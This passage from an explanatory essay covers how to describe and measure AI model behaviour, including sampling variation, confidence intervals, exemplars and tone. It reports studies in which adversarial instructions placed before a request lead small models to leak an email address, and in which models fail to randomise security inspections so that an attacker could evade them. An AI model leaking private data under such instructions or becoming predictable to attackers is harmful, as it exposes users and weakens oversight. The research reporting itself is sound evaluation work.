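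Prototypes seemed more useful in a study of a simulated racing car. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) showed 25 people a typical scene for each of the agent's actions, such as accelerating or braking. Another 25 people read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then judged whether the car would drive safely in 20 scenes. Their ratings were similar for the ten scenes from the normal track. In the ten altered scenes, which had new road types and red obstacles, the people who had seen prototypes better anticipated the car's failures, while the others tended to overestimate its safety.

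However, the car drove safely in all the normal scenes and failed in all the altered ones. A reader could therefore do well by assuming that anything unlike the prototypes was dangerous, without understanding how the car drives. Testing readers on altered scenes that the car handled safely would show whether they had learned more than that from the prototypes. Mentioning millions of simulations may also have made the comparison group too confident.

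### From one answer to the next

Most people who use a chatbot generalise from whatever answers they happen to see, rather than from selected prototypes. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how they do this. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, before and after, on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

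For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers so focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when this would happen. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

Some of people's generalisations were reasonable but wrong. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked who was playing which position in a football team after a series of swaps. People who saw its answer became more confident that it would solve a similar problem with almost identical wording, but it got that one wrong.

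Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's estimated confidence matched the models' performance. If b is the confidence that a model will answer correctly, a right answer adds b points and a wrong one adds α(1 − b). They divided the total by the maximum possible. A larger α represents a more cautious user. An α of 1 corresponds to someone who uses the model when they are more than 50% confident, and an α of 99 to someone who requires 99%.

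At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the worst, 0.466. At 99%, GPT-4 scored lower than Alpaca, 0.379 to 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are serious, because people become overconfident in them.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. With an α of 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. On those questions, their estimated confidence was a little over 60% for both models, so they were about equally bad at anticipating either model's failures. Because the score is an average, GPT-4's lower error rate barely improves its score, and a cautious user might still be safer with GPT-4. These models are now old, and the confidence figures are estimates based on BERT's predictions. The exact ranking therefore matters less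 than the finding that people struggle to predict failures from a single answer.

### Why readers overgeneralise

Exemplars can mislead because of how the author chooses them. A log of 20 middle-band claims will typically contain about 14 approvals and 6 refusals. From it, the author could pick six genuine exemplars that suggest the assistant always refuses such claims, or six that suggest it always approves them. This can happen without dishonesty, because authors are more likely to notice surprising replies and include them.

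Another cause is that exemplars don't show how common each kind of case is. Choosing them at random would fix this, but a random sample of six messages has only about a 1% chance of including a legal threat. A small selection therefore can't both show the exceptions and reflect how common they are.

People also expect a model to be consistent in the way a person is. If a colleague can do difficult calculus, we can safely assume they can add. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people apply this reasoning to AI, treating failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence of poor overall ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In a small comparison using chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that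 people shown one answer predicted another person's performance better than they predicted a language model's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers too may expect it to generalise to related tasks as people do.

The same thing happens with choices that have no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic decisions, such as how much risk to take, and to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals' predictions also followed their own preferences. Experience with AI made no detectable difference to accuracy, so readers of a behaviour description probably won't stop making this error just by using chatbots.

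### Do the remedies work?

Counterexamples are the most direct remedy. If David sees the assistant approve a claim for a cracked £20 mug and decline one for a cracked £120 vase, he has to give up his theory that the type of problem decides the outcome. But the author has to guess David's theory before choosing the counterexample. People may also read too much into a counterexample. BERT's estimates suggest that wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones, and Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest that one silly mistake could make a capable model look useless.

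A contrast pair is two exemplars that are as similar as possible but have different outputs. For example, "I'd like my £30 back" leads to a refund, while "I'd like my £30 back or I'll take legal action" goes to a human. The pair shows the reader which difference matters, and this provides much of what a list of exemplars lacks. Contrast pairs work less well in the middle band, where identical messages can get different replies.

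van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared contrast pairs with rules in two experiments, each with 45 people. An invented system advised diabetes patients to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, based on factors such as exercise, sleep and temperature. One group saw if-then rules with the system's advice. Another saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been right. A third group saw only the advice.

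In the first experiment, participants studied 18 cases and then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones. Neither rules nor examples significantly affected their predictions. Rules, but not examples, helped people identify the factor behind the advice. People who had seen rules also felt they understood the system better, but this feeling was unrelated to how well they predicted its advice.

The system in the second experiment was wrong a third of the time. Both rules and examples led people to follow its advice more often, including when it was wrong, and neither significantly improved their decisions.

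These results don't rule out contrast pairs as a remedy. With about 15 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit. The situations were also fairly intuitive, and people without explanations identified the deciding factor almost 70% of the time, against 33% by chance. Participants said it was hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that people may need more time to work out a boundary from examples. Still, rules didn't improve predictions either, even though they state the boundary explicitly.

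The obvious way to supply the missing frequencies is to state base rates. Gurumoorthy's *ProtoDash* (2017) extends MMD-critic by giving each prototype a weight that indicates its importance. Similarly, labelling the legal threat in the refund exemplars "2 in every 1,000 messages" would correct the impression that one message in six is a threat, but it wouldn't help readers recognise one. Das and colleagues told participants that the propaganda classifier was wrong half the time. Participants still predicted its decision correctly in 57% of the cases it got right and only 43% of those it got wrong, as if they were partly predicting the right answer instead of the model's.

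*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-experts, warns that people may not understand the idea of a typical case. It recommends showing edge cases and the variation within a group, and letting people compare the features of examples side by side. An author could also mark which exemplars came from a random sample and which were picked to show an exception, so that readers at least know which ones they can use to judge frequency.

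### Where examples do better than words

Some categories have no definition. Zubek and Kuncheva cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games. Card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in various ways, but no single feature is common to all games. An author who can't define the assistant's evasiveness can still show several evasive replies. Examples also preserve phrasing, which is probably why a few sample answers beat the written Report Cards on the risk questions.

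Readers can also find things in exemplars that the author never noticed. A prose description includes only what its author thought worth mentioning, and none of the earlier descriptions of the refund assistant mentioned how it words a refusal. In the exemplars, it tells one customer that it can't give a refund "just now" and another that a refund isn't possible "at the moment". Both customers could reasonably take this as an invitation to try again later, which would probably work for the £65 jacket.

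## Describing behaviour that varies from sample to sample

Anna and Ben disagreed about what it means for the assistant to approve 70% of claims between £50 and £100. Anna thought a weighted coin toss decided each claim, while Ben thought the assistant always approves the same 70% and always refuses the rest. If Anna is right, the shop treats customers with identical complaints differently by luck, and anyone refused should ask again. If Ben is right, the assistant follows a rule that is missing from the description, and more testing could uncover it.

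### Two meanings of a rate

A tester can settle the question by sending the same claims more than once. Two replies to the same claim never differ on Ben's reading, but on Anna's they differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the tester sends ten different claims twice each, a single mismatch rules out Ben's reading, while if Anna's is right, there is only a 0.4% chance that all ten pairs match. Sending twenty different claims once each would not distinguish the two readings, because about 14 would be approved under either.

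Many models fall somewhere in between. If p(x) is the probability that the assistant approves claim x, and p̄ is its average over all claims, the law of total variance gives

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x)

The left side is the total variance of the decisions, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average on the right measures variation between runs of the same claim, and the last term measures variation between claims. Anna puts all 0.21 into variation between runs, and Ben puts it all into variation between claims. An assistant that always approves half of the claims and approves the other half with probability 0.4 also has an overall rate of 70%, but its variance is 0.12 between runs and 0.09 between claims. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the same law to whether models answer correctly and adds a term for differences between wordings of the same question.

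Ben's reading is often more accurate for real models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer survey questions in the role of invented people. They sent 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each. In 57% of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time, and in 80% it gave one answer in more than 90% of the runs.

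Refusals follow a similar pattern. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable words. The model refused in 83.1% of its replies. For 68% of the requests, all 20 replies fell into the same category (refusal, partial answer or full answer), while the other 32% got a mixture. The mixtures were concentrated in certain topics. For 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies fell into the same category, but this happened for none of the requests about self-harm. The overall refusal rate doesn't show which topics get mixed replies, which is more useful to know. The 32% probably slightly overstates the variation due to chance, because changes in temperature caused some of the differences. A different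 LLM judge put the figure at 27%.

The random share of the variation also depends on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling accounted for about 11% of the variance in how original the answers were, but 34% of the variance in how much the models produced.

### What a random seed fixes

The randomness in a language model's output comes from outside the network. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) separates the model into a part that calculates next-token probabilities and a sampling function that takes those probabilities and a random number r between 0 and 1. For a middle-band claim, the sampling function could approve if r is below 0.7 and decline otherwise, so the decision is fixed once r is known.

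Computers usually produce such numbers by arithmetic from a starting value, the seed. Fixing the seed s therefore turns the model into a deterministic function of prompt and seed:

y = f(x, s)

The probability M(y|x) is then the share of seeds for which f(x, s) equals y.

A fixed seed lets a tester replay a strange reply, but runs meant to estimate a rate need fresh seeds. If the tester sends Priya's £65 claim ten times with one seed, all ten replies match and Ben seems to be right. If the tester sends 200 different middle-band claims with that seed, and the decision depends only on the first random number, every claim gets the same r and the assistant approves all 200 or declines all 200.

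Reusing a seed reproduces a sample only if the weights, the full context, the sampling method and the numerical environment also stay the same (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). An agent that looks up a customer's account can act differently with the same seed because the account has changed.

The numerical environment is the least obvious of these conditions. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that outputs can change for this reason even when the seed is fixed and the model always takes its most probable token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns that identical requests can produce slightly different outputs, and provides a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help users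 track changes. At a temperature of zero, where the seed should make no difference, Larsen found different decisions across seeds for 5–12% of requests, though inconsistent judging explains some of them.

### Measuring the spread of answers

Garcia-Lorite and Merino treat the whole distribution of answers to a prompt as the thing to describe. After the tester has run the prompt N times and sorted the replies into K outcomes with estimated probabilities p₁ to p_K, two numbers summarise the result. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

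H(p) = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 when every reply has the same outcome. The effective number of outcomes is 2^H. For a middle-band refund claim, whose two outcomes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, H is 0.88 bits and the effective number is 1.84, slightly less than the 2 for a fair coin.

The other number is the total variation distance, the half-sum in the fidelity formula. Here it measures how far the distribution moves when something changes, such as the prompt or the date. If next month's assistant approved 60% of middle-band claims, the distance from this month's distribution would be 0.1.

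In one of their two case studies, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to name the best music album ever, with no explanation. They ran the question 50 times on its own and 50 times after each of several remarks about the user. These are some of the results at a temperature of 0.8:

| Remark before the question | Most frequent answer | Share | Entropy (bits) | Distance from no remark |
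|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *The Dark Side of the Moon* | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
| User is Spanish | *The Dark Side of the Moon* | 80% | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| User is American | *Abbey Road* | 64% | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| User dislikes *The Dark Side of the Moon* | *Abbey Road* | 86% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| User likes Miles Davis | *Kind of Blue* | 98% | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The Miles Davis row shows why a description needs both measures. The remark made the answers more predictable, so entropy fell, but almost none of them were the same as before the remark.

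Small distances in the table are weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Garcia-Lorite and Merino count a change in a probability as a change in behaviour if it exceeds 0.06, or three answers in 50. Two batches of 50 drawn from the same 90/10 distribution would differ by more than that about one time in four. Chance could easily explain the Spanish result but not the American one.

A sample can also miss some outcomes. At the highest temperature, users who disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon* got 7 different albums in 50 runs and 11 in 300. Entropy rose only from 1.74 to 1.85 bits because the four new albums were rare. Missing them is harmless for album recommendations, but if one of the four were a £10,000 refund, a stable entropy would be falsely reassuring. Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that rare events may go unobserved, and that nobody can verify through a company's interface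 that repeated runs are independent.

How a tester sorts replies into outcomes can completely change the result. When the album question allowed 20 words, 23 differently worded replies all named the same album, so counting exact texts would have wrongly suggested great variety. In the other case study, the model had to classify a borrower who was a medium risk under rules in the prompt. With one wording, some replies opened with "High risk", worked through the figures and corrected themselves. These replies are errors if the tester sorts by the opening words, but all 100 replies are correct if the tester reads to the end. Either choice can be valid, because a program that reads only the first line would act on the error, while a person would probably see the correction. The description should therefore state how its author sorted the replies.

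### An interval for a rate

Suppose that a tester draws 200 middle-band claims at random from the shop's logs, sends each one once, and counts 140 approvals. The estimate is 70%, but other rates could have produced the same count. The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, finds the range of plausible rates by solving two equations:

P(X ≥ 140 | p_low) = 0.025

P(X ≤ 140 | p_high) = 0.025

Here X is the number of approvals in 200 independent runs. If the true approval rate were p_low, a count of 140 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were p_high, a count of 140 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving for these rates gives roughly 63% for p_low and 76% for p_high. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many runs.

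The interval is the same whether Anna or Ben is right, because the tester sent each claim only once. It bounds the average approval rate over middle-band claims. If the tester had instead sent Priya's claim 200 times and got the same number of approvals, the interval would bound the approval rate for that claim but not for any other.

Carelessly mixing the two designs makes the result look more precise than it is. Suppose the tester sends 20 claims ten times each and gets 140 approvals. If Ben is right, the ten replies to each claim are copies of one decision, so the tester has only 14 approvals out of 20 decisions. The Clopper–Pearson interval is then 46% to 88%, more than three times as wide as it would be for 200 independent runs.

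### Lumos and claims that run as programs

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, built a programming language for claims of this kind. A claim in Lumos is a program that draws a random prompt, sends it to the model, checks the reply and repeats, then returns an interval for the rate at which the reply passes the check. In slightly simplified notation, a claim about the refund assistant could look like this:

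```
estimateProb 0.05 200 "Clopper-Pearson":
    item   := sample(items costing £51 to £100)
    prompt := format("My {item} arrived broken. Can I have a refund?")
    reply  := L(prompt)
toEstimate(J(reply) = 1)
```

L is the assistant and J is a judge that returns 1 for an approval. The top line specifies 95% confidence from 200 runs. Each run starts from the same state with new random draws, so the runs are independent, as the interval requires, provided the model and the judge keep no memory between them. Lumos can also store people, objects or questions in a graph and build prompts by picking connected items, so a random conversation moves between related questions.

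The program specifies one property of the behaviour and how to test for it. It doesn't predict what the assistant will do with a particular message, so it isn't a description in the way that the Python program is. The prompt distribution is part of the text, so an author can't leave it out.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that take images as well as text, Llava-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on simulated road scenes. The models had to say whether a right turn was possible and whether the vehicle needed to stop. A right turn was always possible, and the need to stop depended on whether there was a barrier ahead. The table gives 95% intervals for the rate of correct answers.

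| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Braking | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's collapse on right turns in the rain a critical safety risk. But a wrong answer there means advising against a turn when the way is clear, which is more overcautious than dangerous. The braking results are more worrying, since in one recorded failure Llava advised that the vehicle needn't stop for a barrier in plain view. Both models did better on braking in the rain, so "rain makes these models worse" would be a poor description.

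Each interval holds only for the scenes its program generates. A program that generated clear and rainy scenes equally often would give Qwen2-VL about 45% on right turns, which is correct for that mixture but describes the model badly in either kind of weather. The models always took their most probable token in these tests, so the rates describe variation between scenes, which is what Ben means by a rate.

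Chaudhary and colleagues also measured how often two small language models reveal an email address when a random adversarial instruction comes before the request. They ran ten versions with 50 prompts each. For every prompt, a separate tool called BEAVER calculated bounds on the probability, across all possible replies, that the model would keep the address private. The bounds averaged 39–90% for Llama 3.2 and 52–76% for Qwen 3. When the researchers instead sampled one reply per prompt, the interval was 94–99% for both models.

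The paper's headline figure, that Qwen 3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information, comes from the BEAVER bounds. Someone using the model with its default settings would see a leak in 1–6% of replies to these prompts. The rates differ because the default settings make unlikely continuations rarer or remove them, so ordinary sampling seldom produces some of the replies that BEAVER includes. BEAVER needs the model's probabilities, so an observer with black-box access can only measure the rate under the available settings.

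Intervals of this kind don't account for the judge's mistakes. If a judge misread 5% of the refund assistant's refusals as approvals, it would report an approval rate of 71.5% instead of 70%. With 200 runs, the interval would be wide enough to include the true rate, but with 20,000 runs it would be about 70.9% to 72.1%, which excludes it.

### Randomness in the four languages

A rate can mean that the model decides afresh each time it receives the same message, or that it treats a given message the same way every time but varies between messages. Prose can express either meaning, as long as the author gives a number instead of "usually" and says which one applies.

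In Python, Anna's and Ben's readings differ by one expression:

```python
random.random() < 0.7                  # Anna: a fresh draw every time
random.Random(message).random() < 0.7  # Ben: the message is the seed
```

Ben's version always treats a repeated message the same way. It matches the overall rate but doesn't predict which claims the real assistant refuses, so it is a placeholder for a rule that nobody has found.

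Programs with a random step also need a different kind of test. If a tester runs a perfect copy of Anna's assistant beside the original and compares single decisions, the two agree on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of middle-band claims. A program that approves all of these claims agrees with the original on 70%, so a test that counts exact matches gives the wrong program the higher score. The tester should compare approval rates instead. The noise term in ROTE doesn't solve this problem, because it applies the same error rate to every input.

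Rules can include probabilities too, as in "Otherwise, approve it with probability 0.7", and so can the transitions in an automaton. This shows where the randomness is and lets a tester calculate a separate interval for each rule. But with three such rules and a 95% interval for each, the chance that at least one interval misses its true rate is about 14%.

A single exemplar doesn't show how much a model's replies vary. In Larsen's tests on Llama, one reply matched the model's most common decision for that request 92.5% of the time. Most requests got consistent replies, so the errors fall on the minority where the decision varied, which are the requests a reader most needs to know about. An author can fix this by showing one reply of each kind and printing a count beside the exemplar, such as "sent 200 times, approved 140 times".

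### Can a model follow a stated rate?

Testers often check a prose description by asking a language model to predict outputs from it. For a random behaviour, the result depends heavily on how they ask. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. A language model playing the refund assistant could likewise approve every middle-band claim, even when given a perfect description.

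GPT-4o was far more accurate when it wrote out a distribution's probabilities in a single reply than when it drew one answer per call. Over five tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.03 for the written probabilities and 0.52 for the drawn answers. The 0.03 is less impressive because the prompt had already stated the distribution. In a harder test with 100 questions from real opinion surveys, GPT-4o's direct estimates of how Americans had answered were at a distance of 0.22 from the true results, against 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated people. A tester should therefore ask a machine reader for a probability rather than a sample decision.

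More capable models have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini 3-series models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. If the models chose all four servers equally often, an attacker would evade inspection 75% of the time. Over 1,024 calls, each model chose at least one server so rarely that an attacker who had watched it would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

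The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared three models before and after this training and found that the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen.

Further training can undo some of the damage. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, worked with a small Qwen model that gave heads a probability of 0.678 when told to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. They rewarded the model for outcomes it had been producing too rarely and penalised those it had been producing too often, which lowered the figure to 0.041. To measure progress, they used

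excess TV = measured TV − the TV expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws

The correction is necessary because even a perfect sampler's draws differ slightly from the target distribution. With 200 draws from a 70/30 distribution, the expected total variation (TV) distance is about 0.026. On five families of distributions that the model hadn't seen in training, excess TV fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Choosing the best temperature for each target only reduced it to 0.478.

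Drawing the random number outside the model is simpler. Gu and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could reliably turn a supplied number between 0 and 1 into a draw from a simple distribution. Models were less reliable when they wrote and ran their own code, because the system that ran it appeared to start from the same seed each time. Gemini 3 Pro sampled correctly once the researchers told it to take a new seed from the clock. A shop that wanted to approve 70% of middle-band claims could have an ordinary program draw the number and pass the result to the assistant.

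Asking the assistant for its own approval rate can't replace repeated runs. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that deployed models' descriptions of themselves don't track their measured answer rates. Different models tend to agree with the same statements, so a model can appear to know itself by describing what a typical language model would do. The researchers therefore tested for self-knowledge using the behaviour that distinguishes each model from the others.

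## Tone, persona and other qualities without sharp boundaries

The Python program for the refund assistant predicts decisions and leaves out the tone. It's tempting to conclude that nobody can write warmth or evasiveness as code, but that could mean any of three things:

- "Evasive" has no finite definition.
- "Evasive" has a definition, but any accurate one has to call a learned classifier, a program that takes its standards from training examples instead of written rules.
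- Whether a reply is evasive depends on who judges it.

Code can describe qualities such as tone and persona unless they have no definition at all. The program can call a classifier if an accurate definition needs one, and the author can specify which judge to use if the answer depends on who is judging.

### Does "evasive" have a definition?

Evasiveness clearly has a finite definition in one sense. If the shop adopts the verdicts of one language model, run with fixed settings, as its standard, then that model is a finite definition, though nobody could read it. The claim that no finite definition exists is more plausible for the ordinary concept of evasiveness.

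The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be a case where neither past usage nor the facts of the case determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, and nobody has decided whether such a substance would count as gold.

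Waismann distinguished vagueness, which more accurate rules can fix, from open texture, which remains because rules can't anticipate every case. An author could make "slightly evasive" less vague by counting a refusal as evasive if it gives no reason, but the term would still have open texture. Suppose customers start using AI agents to make their claims. The assistant sends the agent a precise reason in a data file, while the customer reads only "These things depend on a few factors." Past use of "evasive" doesn't settle whether this reply is evasive, because a reply to a customer used to have only one reader.

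The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. Lawmakers who never thought about toy cars haven't decided whether children's fun is worth some loss of quiet. They could pick a few features of ordinary cars and apply the rule to anything that has them, but Hart objected that this settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's account to AI, argues that the problem is much worse for abstractions such as helpfulness than for vehicles.

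Still, open texture is a weak reason to think that tone in particular can't be described in code, because the refund amounts have it too. If a customer bought a kettle with a £10 voucher and £45 in cash, it is unclear whether the claim is for £45 or £55. The program avoids this question only because somebody else has to supply the amount. Hart also thought that general words would be useless without plain cases on which people agree. A definition of "evasive" that handled the plain cases could have high fidelity, and its author could revise it when a strange case came up.

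Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, doubted that a rule's words settle even the plain cases. His example, which Schauer (2008) discusses, was a working truck that serves as a memorial in the park. Most people would call it a vehicle, but Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the ban on vehicles covered it without considering the ban's purpose. Whether a reply is "evasive" can also depend on purpose, in this case the customer's. A refusal that gives the £100 limit but not the reason for it is frank enough for a customer deciding whether to try again, but it may seem evasive to one who wants to challenge the policy. An author can prevent this confusion by writing "doesn't tell customers why it refused" instead.

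Evasiveness can also depend on facts outside the reply. "These things depend on a few factors" is evasive if the assistant is hiding a simple £100 limit, but honest if several factors do matter. A person, program or language model that reads only the reply can't judge both cases correctly. The tester is missing a fact, which is a different problem from a gap in the meaning of "evasive". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not separating the two problems properly.

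### Counting words

To avoid using a classifier, an author could count apologies as a sign of warmth and hedging words as a sign of evasiveness. Say that the apology words are "sorry", "regret" and "apologise", and the hedging words are "may", "might", "could", "perhaps" and "probably". Here are three invented refusals:

| Reply | Apology words | Hedging words | How most readers would take it |
|---|---|---|---|
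| "We regret that we must refuse your claim. We are sorry that you were careless. Do not write again." | 2 | 0 | Cold and direct |
| "Oh no, your lovely coat! Our limit is £100, so I can't refund this one, but a tailor could probably mend that lining in an afternoon." | 0 | 2 | Warm and direct |
| "Every claim matters to us and gets our full attention. Thank you for choosing our shop!" | 0 | 0 | Friendly and evasive |

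The counts give the wrong result for warmth in all three replies and for evasiveness in the last two. They also fail on ordinary replies. Only one of the assistant's six exemplars contains an apology word, although all six are warm in tone.

Longer word lists would fix some of these errors and cause others, because warmth depends on how a word is used in its sentence. For example, "We are sorry that you were careless" contains the word "sorry" but is an accusation. Subtler counts have the same weakness. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) measures how detached a training text is by comparing its third-person references with its first- and second-person pronouns. On that kind of measure, "I don't care what you want" would score as very personal. Simple counts are clearly not enough, but this doesn't prove that an accurate definition needs a classifier, since someone could always write a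 cleverer program.

Researchers still use word counts to describe persona, partly because they take little compute and anyone can reproduce them. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relied heavily on them to describe the personas of 80 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers selected 27,803 of 345,667 public recordings of agents at work and measured 318 features of each. Of these features, 107 came from LIWC-22, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. The other 211 described the agent's actions, such as how often it planned, and were based on labels from a language model.

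After adjusting for the task and the software around the model, the researchers kept only features that were stable between random halves of a model's runs on a task, differed between models in ways that carried over from one task to another, and had at least 10% of their variance between models. Seventy-nine features remained. Factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, reduced them to six traits. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most "planful" models, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were among the least "energetic".

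The trait names can mislead readers. A "responsible" model is one that uses words like "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", which is little evidence of how carefully it works. Models that scored higher on this trait were somewhat less successful at their tasks (r = −0.31). "Talkative" means writing in full sentences, not writing a lot. The 10% threshold is also low, since a feature can pass even if 90% of its variation is between runs of the same model. The traits therefore describe averages and may be poor guides to a single run.

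Zhao and colleagues also compared the traits with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire and found almost no relationship. The correlation between "energetic" and self-reported extraversion was 0.07. They conclude that models' reports about themselves don't match their behaviour, which fits earlier findings. But this comparison can't show which measure is at fault. A model counts as "energetic" if it writes things like "let me check" and "Great", which may be a poor measure of extraversion.

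### Programs that call a judge

A hybrid description keeps the structure of a program but leaves the interpretation of words to an LLM judge. Its conditions are natural-language predicates, properties stated in words that the judge marks true or false:

```python
def predict(message, amount):
    if judge(message, "mentions legal action"):
        return "pass to a human", {"is warm": 0.95}
    if amount <= 50 or (amount <= 100 and random.random() < 0.7):
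        return "approve", {"is warm": 0.95}
    return "decline", {"is warm": 0.90, "gives no clear reason": 0.80}
```

The judge has two jobs. It reads the customer's message to determine which branch applies, so "my solicitor will be in touch" no longer slips through. During testing, it also reads the assistant's replies, and the tester compares the share of refusals that give no clear reason with the predicted 80%. The description is incomplete without the judge's name, version and instructions, because a different judge could give different results. (Whether such a program really counts as executable is a separate question.)

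The judge also needs a definition of the predicate. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes a procedure for this, in which a language model is given a trait description and writes five pairs of opposite instructions, 40 questions that might bring out the trait, and a prompt for scoring answers from 0 to 100. In a pair for "impolite", one instruction tells the model to be harsh and the other tells it to stay polite. A tester could use the pairs to check the judge, since answers written under the harsh instruction should get higher impoliteness scores. But these answers are likely to be extreme, so a judge could pass this check and still misjudge a reply that is only slightly evasive.

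### Searching for predicates

An author who chooses the predicates by hand may miss the most informative ones. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, search for them automatically. In their method, a predicate φ becomes a feature of a text x. A language model checks whether the predicate is true of the text, and φ(x) is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A statistical model then combines K such features:

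p(x) ∝ exp[ w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x) ]

Here p(x) is a probability distribution over the texts in a collection, and each weight w shows how strongly a predicate distinguishes the texts the model describes. Suppose the model describes the assistant's replies to claims above £100, and the predicate "gives no clear reason" has a weight of 2. A reply that satisfies this predicate is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as one that doesn't but matches it on every other predicate.

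The difficulty is finding the predicates, because a computer can't improve a sentence by small numerical adjustments. Zhong and colleagues get around this as follows:

1. They turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. In place of each predicate, they use a direction in the space of embeddings, which a computer can adjust gradually until the model fits the data.
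2. They sort a sample of texts by how well they match a direction, and ask a language model what distinguishes the texts at one end of the list. It proposes several predicates, and the method keeps those whose 0/1 values follow the direction most closely.
3. They find the predicate that contributes least to the fit, work out a new direction to replace it, and put that direction into words. They repeat this step ten times.

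Zhong and colleagues tested the method on collections of texts for which they already knew the right predicates. They scored the learned predicates by F1, which is 1 if a learned predicate picks out exactly the same texts as the right one. When the task was to sort texts into groups, the method averaged 0.64 over five collections, compared with 0.27 for asking a language model to propose predicates from samples. The method's average fell to 0.56 without the directions and to 0.53 without the repeated replacement.

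The learned predicates were often close to the right ones but not the same. In one collection, the method found "sports" where the right answer was "athlete", and the two picked out almost the same texts (0.98). It also found "music" instead of "artist", a much worse match (0.37). These tests involved topics, places and languages, which have fairly clear boundaries, so they don't show that the method could recover a predicate like "is evasive".

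Zhong and colleagues also applied the method to people's choices between answers from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus. People tended to prefer Llama's answer when the query "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question", and Claude's when the query contained code or was technical. Chatbot Arena's staff had reached similar conclusions by hand.

### VibeCheck

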